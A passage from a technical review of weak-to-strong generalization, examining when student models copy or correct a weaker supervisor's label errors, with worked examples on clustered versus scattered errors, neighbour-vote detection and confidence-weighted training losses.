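More data didn't always help either. On a modified version of the MNIST digits, the student was 1.4 points less accurate than its supervisor with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and only 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. The standard deviation across runs was 1 to 4 points, so the drop in the student's advantage after 1,000 labels is only suggestive.

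### Larger students agree less with the mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that larger students consistently agreed less with their supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, even without early stopping and despite having more capacity to fit them. This is surprising because accuracy fell during training mainly when the student was much larger than its supervisor, which might suggest that the largest students copy the most mistakes.

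They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited. They also cite two earlier studies of knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's predictions. The learning models in those studies matched the predictions surprisingly poorly, even when they had enough capacity to match them closely.

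However, there is a simple argument that this trend must eventually reverse. A capable enough student could represent exactly how its supervisor answers, including its mistakes. Nothing else would fit the weak labels as well, so with enough labels the student should learn to answer the same way.

The argument may apply only to students far more capable than their supervisors, because a model can be better at a task without being able to simulate a particular weaker model. Copying could therefore fall as students grow, then rise once they are large enough. The experiments may have covered only the range where it falls.

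The two claims also concern different amounts of training. The keyword rule for film reviews, which is wrong on 20% of reviews in the simplified version, shows how both could be true. Suppose a linear student's two features are the meaning of the review and the part of the keyword signal that the meaning doesn't predict. The student starts from zero and reduces its squared error by gradient descent, making many small adjustments. It learns each feature at a speed proportional to the square of the feature's size, so a feature a tenth as large takes a hundred times as long to learn.

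Let s be the size of the keyword feature relative to the meaning feature, and let one unit of time be how long the student takes to learn 63% of what it will eventually learn about meaning. At time t, its prediction for a mislabelled review is

0.6(1 − e^(−t)) − 1.6(1 − e^(−s²t))

where a positive value means that the student gives the right answer. The first term is what it has learned about meaning, and the second is what it has learned about the keyword.

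| Relative size of the keyword feature (s) | When the student starts copying the rule's mistakes |
|---|---|
| More than 0.61 | From the start |
| 0.5 | After 1.2 units of time |
| 0.1 | After 47 units |
| 0.01 | After about 4,700 units |

If larger students represent the keyword less prominently relative to the meaning, they will copy fewer mistakes than smaller students after the same amount of training. But every student in the table eventually copies all the mistakes. A student with no keyword feature would be an exception, since a linear student filters out any part of an error that it can't represent, as Li and Cai showed. A shortage of labels can also limit copying, as *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* showed for linear models.

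So we can't tell from the trend Burns and colleagues found what would happen with much more data. To find out, researchers could train students of several sizes on far more weak labels and check whether the larger ones still agree less with the supervisor's mistakes.

### Copied mistakes and hard questions

Agreement on the supervisor's mistakes also overstates copying. A two-way question has only one wrong answer, so whenever the student and the supervisor are both wrong, they agree. The student may have learned the mistake from the weak labels, or the question may be hard for both models.

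A rough estimate from the language charts published by Burns and colleagues shows how much this matters. Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of questions. A typical student agrees with it on about 90% of the questions it gets right and about 70% of those it gets wrong. The student's errors are then

- 10% of 60, or 6 points, on questions that the supervisor got right
- 70% of 40, or 28 points, on questions that the supervisor got wrong.

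We can count 28 of the student's 34 points of error as copied mistakes only if the student would otherwise have answered all of those questions correctly. For a fair comparison, we need the same student's error rate on those questions when it is trained on true labels.

The agreement charts don't include this comparison, but we can work through an example. Suppose the student would score 82% if trained on true labels, which is the average Burns and colleagues report for such training on a subset of their language tasks. Its error rate would then be 18%.

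If all 18 points fell on questions that the supervisor also got wrong, shared difficulty would account for 18 of the 28 points and the weak labels for the other 10. If the student's errors were unrelated to the supervisor's, only about 7 of the 18 points would fall on those questions, leaving 21 for the weak labels. The weak labels would therefore account for between 10 and 21 points, instead of 28. Copying could still be a major source of error, but we can't conclude from the original estimate that it is the main one.

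Even the corrected figure may include mistakes that the student didn't copy. A student that learns from inaccurate labels may learn the task less well and make mistakes of its own. When a question has only two possible answers, we can't tell these mistakes from copied ones.

Goel and colleagues did compare their weakly trained students with students trained on true labels. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but the students trained on true labels got right, the weakly trained students had the 71.9% accuracy mentioned in the previous section, so they got 28.1% wrong. Shared difficulty is a poor explanation for these mistakes, although some may be ordinary variation between training runs. The weakly trained students were trained with the objective that favours confident answers, which Burns and colleagues found reduced copying, so plain fine-tuning might have produced a higher error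 rate.

The finding about larger students needs the same correction. Larger models make fewer mistakes on hard questions whatever labels they learn from, so their agreement with the supervisor's mistakes could fall even if they copied more. Here is an invented example:

| Error rate on questions the supervisor got wrong | Small student | Large student |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on weak labels | 80% | 60% |
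| Trained on true labels | 75% | 25% |
| Difference due to the weak labels | 5 points | 35 points |

The large student agrees less with the mistakes, but the weak labels do it much more harm.

PGR partly avoids this problem because it compares each student with the same model trained on true labels. PGR rose with student size on the language tasks, so larger students lost a smaller share of the possible improvement, but on the chess puzzles it fell as the student grew, for any given supervisor. These results support the idea that larger students resist weak-label errors better only on the language tasks.

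Newer models can also miss most of the possible improvement. Most of the existing methods that Wen and colleagues tried on Qwen models reached a PGR of only about 0.2, but PGR doesn't measure how many of the remaining mistakes the students copied.

A student that repeats its supervisor's mistake may still have the information needed to avoid it. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned students on weak labels, then used true labels to train a linear classifier on the students' internal representations. The classifier was right 78% of the time on average, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on the original models and 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels. Training on weak labels had therefore made the true answers easier to read from the representations. The classifier was also noticeably more accurate than the students' own answers.

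### Mistakes that students did not make before training

Speech recognition offers another way to separate copying from shared difficulty. There are many ways to mishear a word, so if a student and its supervisor make exactly the same mistake, that is stronger evidence of copying than if they mishear the same word differently. Researchers can also check whether the student made that mistake before training.

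*Pseudo2Real* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) studied English speech in ten African accents with Whisper speech recognition models. In one training recording, the supervisor transcribed "survived" as "as a vif". A student trained on the supervisor's transcripts later transcribed "survives" as "is a vice" in a new recording, although it had got that word right before training. The weak labels seem to have taught it a mistake that carried over to new speech.

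Models trained on machine transcripts also did worse on average than models trained on true ones. Lin and colleagues measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. For the smallest Whisper model, it was 89.3% after training on machine transcripts and 62.6% after training on true ones. For a larger model, the figures were 47.2% and 41.0%. The supervisor and student were the same model in these tests, so the student had no extra capability to help it correct the supervisor's mistakes.

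Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets*, directly measured how often a student copied wrong words from its labels. The student had been trained on audiobook recordings and was then fine-tuned to transcribe telephone calls to a bank, using labels from Whisper models. Before fine-tuning, a given wrong word from the labels appeared in only 10–30% of the student's sampled transcripts. After ordinary fine-tuning, the student reproduced nearly 100% of the wrong words, and shared difficulty can't explain most of that increase.

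This count seems to cover the training recordings, which the student had gone through five times, so much of the copying may be memorisation. But the label errors also made the student less accurate on new calls. With labels from the best Whisper model, its word error rate on test calls was 17.2%, compared with 10.3% after training on true transcripts. The Whisper labels had an error rate of 14.6% on the training calls, so the student probably ended up less accurate than its supervisor, even though it could have become more accurate.

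The same labels did less harm when Kumar and colleagues used them to compute rewards. The student produced four transcripts of each recording, and training favoured those closer than average to the weak label. This student copied 68% of the wrong words in labels with one mistake and 27% in labels with eleven or more. Its word error rate on test calls was 12.2%. Training could reinforce a wrong word only if it appeared in one of the student's own transcripts, which was uncommon. With true transcripts as labels, the reward method was slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, so its advantage came from handling wrong labels better.

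Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, tested whether language models copy a specific mistake from their supervisors. They trained supervisors from the Qwen3, Qwen3.5, Llama and Olmo 3 families to list eight scored items but stop one item early about 20% of the time. Before fine-tuning, the students made this mistake in at most one of 808 samples. After fine-tuning on the supervisors' outputs, the students' error rates rose by 19 to 23 percentage points, to roughly the supervisors' rates.

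This shows that current models can learn a mistake they almost never made before, though it is not weak-to-strong training because the supervisors were larger than the students.

The training method made a large difference here too. Li and colleagues also let students write their own lists while the supervisor graded each step. In one version, the students' error rates rose by 13 to 23 points within 42 training steps. In another version, where the push towards a choice depends on how often the student already makes it, the rates rose by less than 0.05 points.

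But when the researchers trained a Qwen3 student five times longer with this second method, it learned the mistake in three of eight runs. Qwen3 students that already made the mistake in just 0.11% of samples also learned it within the original 42 steps. A student that has not copied a mistake after a short training run may still copy it later.

### Imitation does not show that mistakes were clustered

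The shortened lists in Li and colleagues' experiment were scattered at random through the supervisors' training data, yet the students learned to make the mistake at about the same rate. The students sampled their answers, so a mistake with a 20% probability appeared about 20% of the time. When the Qwen3 students always chose the most likely next step, nearly all their lists were complete, because the correct ending was still the more common one, much as in a majority vote among neighbours.

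A student can also memorise scattered wrong labels one by one if trained for long enough. In Oh and colleagues' simulation, the mislabelled images were mixed with correctly labelled images of the same hard kind, but the student eventually fitted the wrong labels.

To link copying to clusters, we would need to know where the supervisor's mistakes lie in the student's representation. If clustering is the cause, copied mistakes should have mostly wrongly labelled neighbours, and corrected mistakes should have mostly correctly labelled ones. Students trained on true labels should also correctly answer many of the questions on which mistakes were copied; otherwise, the cluster might just be a group of hard questions. The agreement figures from Burns and colleagues show how often students repeated their supervisors' mistakes, but not whether those mistakes were close together.

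## What do experiments show when the pattern of wrong labels is known?

Researchers can study how the position of wrong labels affects a student by choosing which labels to corrupt or by measuring where a real supervisor's mistakes fall.

### Mistakes that depend only on the class

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added randomly labelled ones. With 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one, about 10.9% of the labels for each handwritten digit were right, and each of the nine wrong labels made up about 9.9%. The best network still classified 91% of test digits correctly.

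They then made some wrong labels more common than others. With 20 noisy labels for every reliable one, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one. Choosing digits that networks often confuse with the right one as the more common wrong labels made little difference.

In these experiments, an image's chance of getting a wrong label depended on its class but not on the individual image. The right label was therefore the most common one in every part of a class, and the errors were scattered no matter how many there were. The experiments measured how many scattered errors a network can tolerate, but they didn't test clustered errors.

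Even with scattered errors, the right label had to appear many times, as well as being common relative to the wrong ones. To reach 90% accuracy, a network needed about 2,000 reliable labels when there were 10 noisy labels for each reliable one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

Accuracy also doesn't measure everything a network learns from wrong labels. Drory and colleagues found that a network's output probabilities for an image roughly match the mix of labels on nearby training images. A network can therefore give substantial probability to a wrong label that is common among those images, even when its top answer is right.

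### The same mistakes in clusters

To create clustered errors, Drory and colleagues trained a network on true labels and used its internal features to divide each class into groups of similar images. They then gave every image in one group the same wrong label. With five groups per class, this corrupts about 20% of the labels.

Like the random noise described earlier, these errors give each class one possible wrong label, and they differ only in where they occur. Networks withstood the random noise until nearly half the labels were wrong, but with the clustered errors, accuracy fell roughly in step with the share of corrupted labels. This happened on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs.

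This is the clearest evidence that the position of errors matters when the error rate stays the same. The result may also extend to groups that are less isolated than those in the theory. K-means, the grouping method, divides a class into parts even when there are no gaps between them, so some of the corrupted groups probably had many correctly labelled neighbours along their edges, but the networks still learned the mistakes.

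But these networks were trained from scratch, so everything they learned about the images came from the corrupted labels. A pretrained student might be more robust to the same clusters. The corrupted groups were also an extreme case, because every label in them was wrong. Drory and colleagues cite a milder case, in which Tomašev and Buza made an image more likely to get a wrong label if it was close to many others. Nearest-neighbour classifiers were much less robust to this than to uniform noise.

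### Mistakes that are easy or hard for a language model to copy

Burns and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind with language models. In the first, the supervisor and the student were both linear classifiers on one model's representation of science questions. The supervisor could use only the first part of the representation and the student could use all of it, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly.

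| Wrong labels | Result |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's own mistakes | The student barely improved on the supervisor and agreed with it much more often than the supervisor was right |
| The same number of random errors | The student was much more accurate than its labels |
| One supervisor's own mistakes, plus random errors | The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the random errors |

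In the last case, the student seems to have removed the random errors and kept the supervisor's own errors. These results fit the linear theory of Li and Cai, in which a student inherits only the part of an error that it can represent.

The second experiment used several language tasks. Burns and colleagues started with true labels and flipped as many of them as a small model would get wrong, so the error rate was the same whichever labels they flipped. They describe three of the outcomes in words:

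- When they flipped random labels, the student often kept improving throughout training and didn't learn the errors.
- When the wrong labels were the small model's own mistakes, the student often improved at first and then began to learn the mistakes.
- When they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, the student learned the mistakes much sooner.

They also tried flipping the labels of the shortest prompts, of the examples a strong model trained on true labels was least sure about, and of the examples it most confidently got right. They show these results only in charts. PGR varied widely across all six kinds of error.

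Comparing random errors with errors on the longest prompts is close to a test of clustering. A paraphrase of a very long prompt is usually long too, so most neighbours of a wrong label would also have wrong labels, while most neighbours of a random error would have right ones. To copy the errors on long prompts, the student has to answer shorter prompts correctly and reverse the right answer on the longest ones. This rule is unusual, but length is presumably easy for a language model to detect. However, Burns and colleagues didn't measure how close together the long prompts were in the student's representation, and long prompts may also be harder than short ones.

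The third experiment changed the student's input instead of the labels. Burns and colleagues added to every prompt a sentence giving the weak supervisor's answer as the writer's opinion. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the training objective that favours confident answers, it fell from about 0.8 to about 0.05, although PGR was noticeably higher on a few tasks.

The supervisor made the same mistakes as before, so the added sentence must explain the drop. Among prompts with the same true answer, the wrongly labelled ones now all contained one opinion and the correctly labelled ones all contained the other, which made the two groups easy to separate. Ordinary inputs don't include the supervisor's answer, but a student that could predict that answer well would have nearly the same information.

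### What did the film-review test measure?

Nobody designed the keyword rule's mistakes on film reviews to be scattered or clustered, so Lang and colleagues had to estimate how they were connected to correct labels. They used paraphrases as neighbours. For each mislabelled review, they produced a correctly labelled neighbour in three steps:

1. A paraphrase model rewrites the review without "incredible" or "horrible". For example, "an incredible burden" becomes "a burden".
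2. GPT-4 rewrites a sentence to include the word that leads the rule to the right label, such as "a horrible burden".
3. A classifier trained on true labels checks that the review still belongs to the same true class. If it doesn't, they try again.

They then trained five students on different subsets of the weak labels. For each student, they divided its accuracy on these new neighbours by its accuracy on the correctly labelled reviews. The lowest of the five ratios is their estimate of the expansion parameter c.

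| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated c | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Rule's error rate | 11% | 33% |
| Student's error rate, worst of five runs | 4% | 35% |
| Rule's accuracy | 89.5% | 67.1% |
| Student's accuracy, average of five runs | 95.5% | 69.1% |

The student improved more on the class with higher expansion, but this is weaker evidence for the theorem than it seems. The procedure gives every mislabelled review a correctly labelled neighbour, so c falls below 1 only if a student does worse on these neighbours than on other correctly labelled reviews.

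If the student is robust, it gives a review and its paraphrase the same answer, and the ratio is roughly the share of the rule's mistakes that the student corrects, divided by the student's accuracy on correctly labelled reviews. Our earlier estimates of those quantities, from the student's error and disagreement rates, give 0.86/0.97, or about 0.89, for negative reviews and 0.41/0.77, or about 0.53, for positive ones. Both are close to the measured values of c. The measured c is therefore largely another measure of how much the student corrected, and we should expect it to be higher where the student improved more.

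The student that sees only word counts follows the keyword, so it would get every rewritten review right. If we ignored failures of robustness, as Lang and colleagues do when they compute their bounds, we would give this student a perfect c of 1. Yet in the experiment, its accuracy was exactly the same as the rule's in both classes.

Comparing this student with the SentenceBERT student is more informative than comparing the two classes, because both students learned from the same imperfect labels and differed mainly in their representation. The SentenceBERT student was on average 6 points more accurate on negative reviews but only 2 points more accurate on positive reviews, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of 4.6 points between runs.

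The comparison between classes is also complicated because, as mentioned earlier, the rule mislabels three times as large a share of the positive reviews as of the negative ones. This could lower the student's accuracy and also the measured c, which Lang and colleagues calculate from the trained students' answers.

Wei and colleagues' condition requires sets of mislabelled reviews to have enough correctly labelled neighbours, and the score needed to meet it rises with the error rate. In a test of this condition, the positive reviews scored 0.32 but needed 0.49, while the negative reviews scored 0.17 and needed only 0.12. The positive reviews therefore failed, although their score would have been enough at the negative reviews' error rate.

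A fairer comparison would remove about three quarters of the mislabelled positive reviews at random, so that 11% of the labels in each class were wrong. More data would also help, because the rule labels only 6% of reviews, which leaves roughly 100 mislabelled negative reviews and 160 mislabelled positive ones in a set of 25,000.

### When the supervisor learned from unbalanced data

A supervisor can also pick up systematic mistakes from unbalanced training data. If most cows in its training photographs stand in pastures and most camels stand in deserts, it may do badly on the minority group, which includes cows in deserts.

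Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied when a student can still improve on such a supervisor. They separately varied the minority group's share of two datasets. The supervisor trains on the first, where the share is ℓ, and then labels the second, where the share is u, for the student.

In their mathematical model, the supervisor and the student can both represent the true answer exactly. The supervisor makes mistakes because it learns from a limited number of noisy labels and spreads them over extra features, such as the background. Suppose the student's background features have nothing in common with the supervisor's, and the student has plenty of weak labels. The formulas for average squared error then simplify to

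supervisor's error = p + s(t − ℓ)²

student's error = 1 + s(u − ℓ)²

Here t is the minority share in the test data, and p is one plus the number of background features the supervisor uses. The quantity s is the squared distance between the two groups in those features, relative to the variance within each group. Both errors are in the same units, which depend on the label noise and the amount of training data.

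The student's advantage shrinks with the square of the mismatch between u and ℓ. For example, suppose the minority share is 0.4 in the supervisor's data, 0.1 in the student's data and 0.5 in the test data. The supervisor's error is then p + 0.01s and the student's is 1 + 0.09s, so the student is less accurate than its supervisor when the groups are far enough apart that s is greater than 12.5(p − 1).

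If the shares match, the student improves on even a heavily biased supervisor. When both are 0.1, the supervisor's error on a balanced test is p + 0.16s and the student's is 1. This happens because a fitted model is most reliable near the average of its training data. A student that ignores the background learns the supervisor's behaviour averaged over the backgrounds in its own data. If the two datasets have the same mix, the supervisor is most reliable at that average.

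The supervisor's formula seems to contain a mistake. If the supervisor's training data is balanced, the formula adds 0.25s to the supervisor's error on each group but nothing to its error on an equal mixture of the two. The error on the mixture should be the average of the errors on the groups, so it should also include 0.25s. The derivation treats the groups as a single cloud whose centre moves as the minority share changes.

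We can redo the calculation with two separate groups in the simplest case, where the supervisor uses one background feature and the student uses none. On a balanced test, the errors are

supervisor's error = 1 + [1 + s/4 + s(0.5 − ℓ)²] / V

student's error = 1 + s(u − ℓ)² / V

where V = 1 + sℓ(1 − ℓ). The student's error still grows with the square of the mismatch, and matching shares are still best for the student. But with shares of 0.4 and 0.1, the student is now more accurate than the supervisor however far apart the groups are. So the effect of a mismatch survives the correction, but this example of a student doing worse than its supervisor does not.

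Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of a mismatch on real images. They made ten supervisor–student pairs from five pretrained vision models and trained only the final classification layer of each. In the original training data for each of the four tasks, a feature such as the background usually predicts the right answer, and the images where it doesn't make up the minority group. All the test sets were balanced between groups.

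| Dataset | Original minority share | Balanced supervisor: gain rose with more minority images | Biased supervisor: gain fell as student's data became balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird type and background) | 5% | 10 of 10 pairs | 7 of 10 pairs |
| BFFHQ (age and gender) | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BG-COCO (cats or dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 5% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 (object and background) | 0% | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

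The gain is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's. When the supervisor had learned from the unbalanced data, the average gain was positive on all four datasets as long as the student's data was equally unbalanced. The gain shrank as the student's data became more balanced, even though we usually want balanced training data.

The number of wrong labels may be part of the explanation. Suppose a biased supervisor is right on 95% of majority images and 60% of minority images. If 5% of the student's images are from the minority, about 7% of the weak labels are wrong. If half are, 22.5% are wrong, and most of the additional errors are on minority images. The experiment therefore changes both how many labels are wrong and how the errors are split between the two groups. Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether the mislabelled images were close together in the student's representation.

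Still, these results are a reason not to assume that a student will inherit every systematic mistake. A student can do better than a supervisor that is unreliable on a whole recognisable group, perhaps because the student sees few wrongly labelled examples from that group.

### How could we isolate clustering in a pretrained student?

Only Drory and colleagues changed the position of the wrong labels while keeping their number and kind the same, and their networks were not pretrained. Burns and colleagues used pretrained students and kept the error rate fixed, but they selected errors by features such as prompt length rather than by position in the student's representation.

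To combine the strengths of both experiments, researchers could start with true labels and a pretrained student. They would then corrupt the same share of each class in several ways:

- at random
- in groups of examples that are close together in the student's representation before training
- in groups that are close together in another model's representation but spread out in the student's.

Comparing the two kinds of group would separate clustered errors from systematic ones, because both kinds of mistake would follow a pattern but only one would form clusters for this student. Researchers could also vary the share of wrong labels in a group, from just over half to all, and scatter the remaining errors elsewhere to keep the total number of errors the same.

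Experiments would need to test each student on new examples from inside and outside the corrupted groups, and compare it with the same model trained on true labels, in case some groups are harder even with correct labels. They would also need to measure accuracy throughout training, because a student may learn scattered mistakes later than clustered ones.

If correction depends mainly on neighbouring labels, the student should copy the mistakes that are close together in its own representation and correct most of the others. If it also corrects groups of nearby examples whose labels are all wrong, the correction must come from something else, such as what the student learned about the task in pretraining.

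## Can clustered errors be found and repaired without true labels?

A common way to look for wrong labels is to compare each label with the labels of similar examples. If a film review labelled "positive" has 24 neighbours and 23 of them are labelled "negative", its label is probably wrong. This method finds scattered errors, because most of their neighbours have correct labels. In the middle of a cluster of errors, the neighbours have the same wrong label, so the comparison shows no disagreement.

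### A vote among neighbours

We can try this on the earlier grid of 10,000 points that all have the same true answer. Each point has 24 neighbours, and the supervisor labels 400 points wrongly. The detector flags a label if more than half of the neighbouring labels differ from it.

When the errors are scattered at random, the detector flags practically all 400 of them and almost no correct labels. When they fill a 20 by 20 block, it flags only 12. Errors in the middle have no correctly labelled neighbours, and even those on a straight edge have only 10 out of 24. Correct labels are in the majority only around the three errors nearest each corner.

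Correcting those 12 labels exposes a few more errors, so we can repeat the vote until no more labels change. By then the vote has corrected 48 errors and left the other 352, which form a block with rounded corners.

We could instead drop the 1,000 labels that conflict most with their neighbours. If the errors are scattered, this removes all of them, along with about 600 correct labels. If the errors form a block, only 320 points have any conflicting neighbour, so we have to pick the other 680 at random, and about 240 errors remain. We also lose the 176 correct labels just outside the block, which were the only nearby evidence that the block's labels were wrong.

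Taking a majority vote over more neighbours can correct a small cluster of errors. With 50 neighbours, an error in an isolated cluster of 20 has at most 19 wrongly labelled neighbours, so most of its neighbours have correct labels. But if we collect ten times as many weak labels, the same region contains 200 errors, and the 50 nearest neighbours may all be among them. We could widen the vote again, but at some point it starts to include examples with a different true answer.

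### Neighbour votes in a real student

EleutherAI tested neighbour votes with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The researchers represented each example by the pretrained student's activations at layer 16 of 32, and let the 50 nearest training examples vote with their weak labels. They tried three uses of the vote:

- answering the test questions directly
- dropping the 10% of training labels that conflicted most with the vote
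- replacing the training labels with the vote's answers.

All three did worse overall than ordinary weak-to-strong training, although the votes occasionally beat the student on individual datasets. Replacing the vote with a simple linear classifier didn't help. Using more than 50 neighbours gradually improved the vote on some datasets but made it steadily worse on most.

The team also tried TopoFilter, which links neighbouring examples that have the same label, keeps the largest connected group for each label and then removes outliers. This could in principle remove a whole cluster of errors, because a block of wrong labels is cut off from the main group with that label. But it would also remove a small, unusual group whose labels are correct. TopoFilter did no better than the other filters.

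We would expect these results if many of the supervisor's errors were clustered, since the vote would then leave most of them in place. But the results don't prove clustering, because scattered errors could also produce them. Ordinary training may already correct scattered errors, in which case dropping them would help little, and the vote would also remove some correct labels on unusual examples. The middle-layer activations may also group reviews by topic more than by sentiment, which would make the neighbours uninformative whether or not the errors were clustered. EleutherAI itself suggests that ordinary training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks.

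Researchers could separate these explanations by using the true labels to count how many of the dropped labels were wrong and to check whether the remaining errors had mostly mislabelled neighbours.

A more recent method measures how much several supervisors agree, both on an example and on its neighbours. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, used it to train a model that judges individual steps of biological reasoning. Each step gets a self-consensus score of 1 minus the variance of the supervisors' yes-or-no labels. With five supervisors, the score is 1 if they all agree and 0.76 if they split three to two. The neighbourhood score is the average self-consensus of the 20 nearest steps. Chan and colleagues sort the steps into four groups by whether each score is high or low, then balance the groups in training or leave some out. They report competitive accuracy with fewer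 weak labels.

If all the supervisors made the same mistake across a whole region, that mistake would get the highest possible score on both measures. The supporting theorem rules this case out by assuming that the reliability score equals the probability that the label is right.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose a detector finds a pocket of 100 reviews labelled "negative" in a region where the other labels are all "positive". The supervisor may have mislabelled a whole kind of review, or it may have correctly labelled a kind of negative review that resembles positive ones. The reviews, the labels and the student's representation are the same in both cases, and so is every student we could train on them. Any procedure that uses only this information must treat the pocket the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

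Li and Cai prove a result of this kind for a linear student, using the two situations mentioned earlier. Each input consists of three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. The supervisor's label is 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z.

| | True answer is ½u + v | True answer is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
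| Student's squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Better choice | Use the supervisor's labels directly | Train the student |

Without true labels, we can't tell which of the two worlds we are in. Any rule for choosing, including a random one, makes the wrong choice at least half the time in one of them. Collecting more unlabelled data or training more candidate students doesn't help.

Outside knowledge can sometimes rule out one of the worlds. If we knew the exact equation that turned the truth into the supervisor's labels, we could work backwards to recover part of the truth. We still couldn't recover anything that every supervisor's equation discards. We also have no such equation for a person or a large language model.

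### How many true labels would settle it?

A few true labels can be enough to decide whether training the student helps. In Li and Cai's theory, the number needed is proportional to the noise in those labels divided by the square of the margin between the two options, so halving the margin quadruples the number of labels needed.

In their simulations, when every such decision depended on the same unknown quantity, 100 to 110 true labels were enough to get the whole set right 90% of the time, whether the set had 2 decisions or 256. When the unknown quantities were unrelated, the number needed rose from 175 for 2 decisions to 749 for 256.

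These figures assume that the true labels come from inputs drawn at random, which is inefficient for a rare cluster. If the cluster makes up 1% of inputs, 100 random labels miss it completely 37% of the time, and 300 miss it 5% of the time. Li and Cai prove that the worst-case cost of choosing the wrong supervisors includes a term of exactly this form:

p × B² × (1 − p)ⁿ

for each region, where p is the region's share of inputs, B limits how large the true answer can be there, and n is the number of true labels.

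We need fewer true labels if we sample only from the regions we suspect. Suppose either 80% of the weak labels in a region are right or 80% are wrong. If we check 11 of them against true labels and go with the majority, we reach the wrong conclusion about 1.2% of the time. If we sampled at random from all inputs, we would need about 1,100 true labels to get 11 from a region that makes up 1% of inputs.

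Neighbour-based methods can help us choose which regions to check, even though they can't show whether the labels there are correct. For example, we could check any compact group whose labels differ from those around it, or any group where the student's answers changed late in training. An isolated group with uniform labels may show neither sign, so it is also worth dividing the representation into groups and checking a few labels in each.

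Measuring expansion also takes true labels, and the precision of Lang and colleagues' estimate depends on how many errors we have found. If 5% of the weak labels are wrong, we have to check about 2,000 to find 100 errors. We could use those same 2,000 true labels to measure the student's accuracy directly, to within about a percentage point.

### Using true labels from another dataset

Sometimes true labels are available for a related task. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a supervisor's answer was right from the supervisor's internal activations. For general-knowledge questions, they trained the network on one multiple-choice dataset with true labels. The network then scored the supervisor's answers on five other datasets, and the student trained on the highest-scoring answers.

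With Qwen3-0.6B as the supervisor, about 98% of the selected answers were right. A 13-billion-parameter student with a supervisor from the OLMo2 family reached 80.9% accuracy when trained on the selected labels, compared with 74.7% on randomly chosen weak labels and 81.2% on true labels. In six of eight supervisor–student pairs, results with the selected labels were either better than with true labels or not significantly different. On chess puzzles, the same student reached only 41.5%, compared with 54.5% with true labels.

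This method can detect a mistake in the middle of a cluster because it doesn't use the neighbouring labels. But the supervisor's activations must contain some sign of the mistake that resembles one in the labelled dataset. The predictions became less reliable when Uzunoğlu and colleagues moved the network between types of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

They also show how to choose a cutoff score using a small sample of true labels from the new task. In one test, they aimed for at most 10% wrong labels and kept the highest-scoring 16% of examples. The 10% limit applies to the selected labels as a whole, so the remaining errors could all be in one cluster.

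### Rewarding the student's confidence

Other remedies rely on what the student already knows. With the term that Burns and colleagues added to favour confident answers, the training objective becomes:

loss = (1 − a) × CE(student, weak label) + a × CE(student, student's current answer)

CE is cross-entropy, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from a target. The student's current answer counts as a definite yes or no, and the weight a sets its importance relative to the weak label. Over the first fifth of training, Burns and colleagues raised a from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

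The confidence term helped a lot when the student was much more capable than its supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, median PGR on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the capability gap was large, stopping training at the ideal moment improved PGR by 15 percentage points without the term, but by only about 5 points with it. This suggests that the term reduced how many of the supervisor's mistakes the student learned late in training. For smaller students, the term was slightly harmful.

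The two parts of the loss are equivalent to a single target that mixes the weak label with the student's current answer. If the weak label is also a definite yes or no, the target probability for the right answer is as follows:

| Weak label | Student's current answer | Target at a = 0.5 | Target at a = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.5 | 0.25 |
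| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

At a = 0.75, the target always favours the answer the student already gives. If the student is right across a cluster of wrong labels, the confidence term protects its answers, even where no neighbour has a correct label. If the student has already learned the cluster's wrong labels, both parts of the loss reinforce the mistake. The confidence term can also protect the student's mistakes against correct labels.

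It therefore matters when the confidence term reaches full strength. In the earlier film-review model, a student whose keyword feature is half the size of its meaning feature starts copying the rule's mistakes after 1.2 units of time. The confidence term should tend to preserve the right answers if it reaches full strength before then, and the mistakes if it reaches full strength later.

The evidence from smaller models is weak. EleutherAI found that the confidence term gave better results than plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). The GPT-4 experiments also showed little benefit at a comparable gap in model size, so EleutherAI's result doesn't tell us much about larger students.

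### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues use the student's confidence to choose training examples. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they keep the examples on which the student is most confident and train it on their weak labels again, with a different loss:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability the student gives to the weak label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient from each label is p^q times what it would be under cross-entropy. If q is 0.5, the gradient is a tenth of its cross-entropy size when p is 1%, and almost unchanged when p is 99%.

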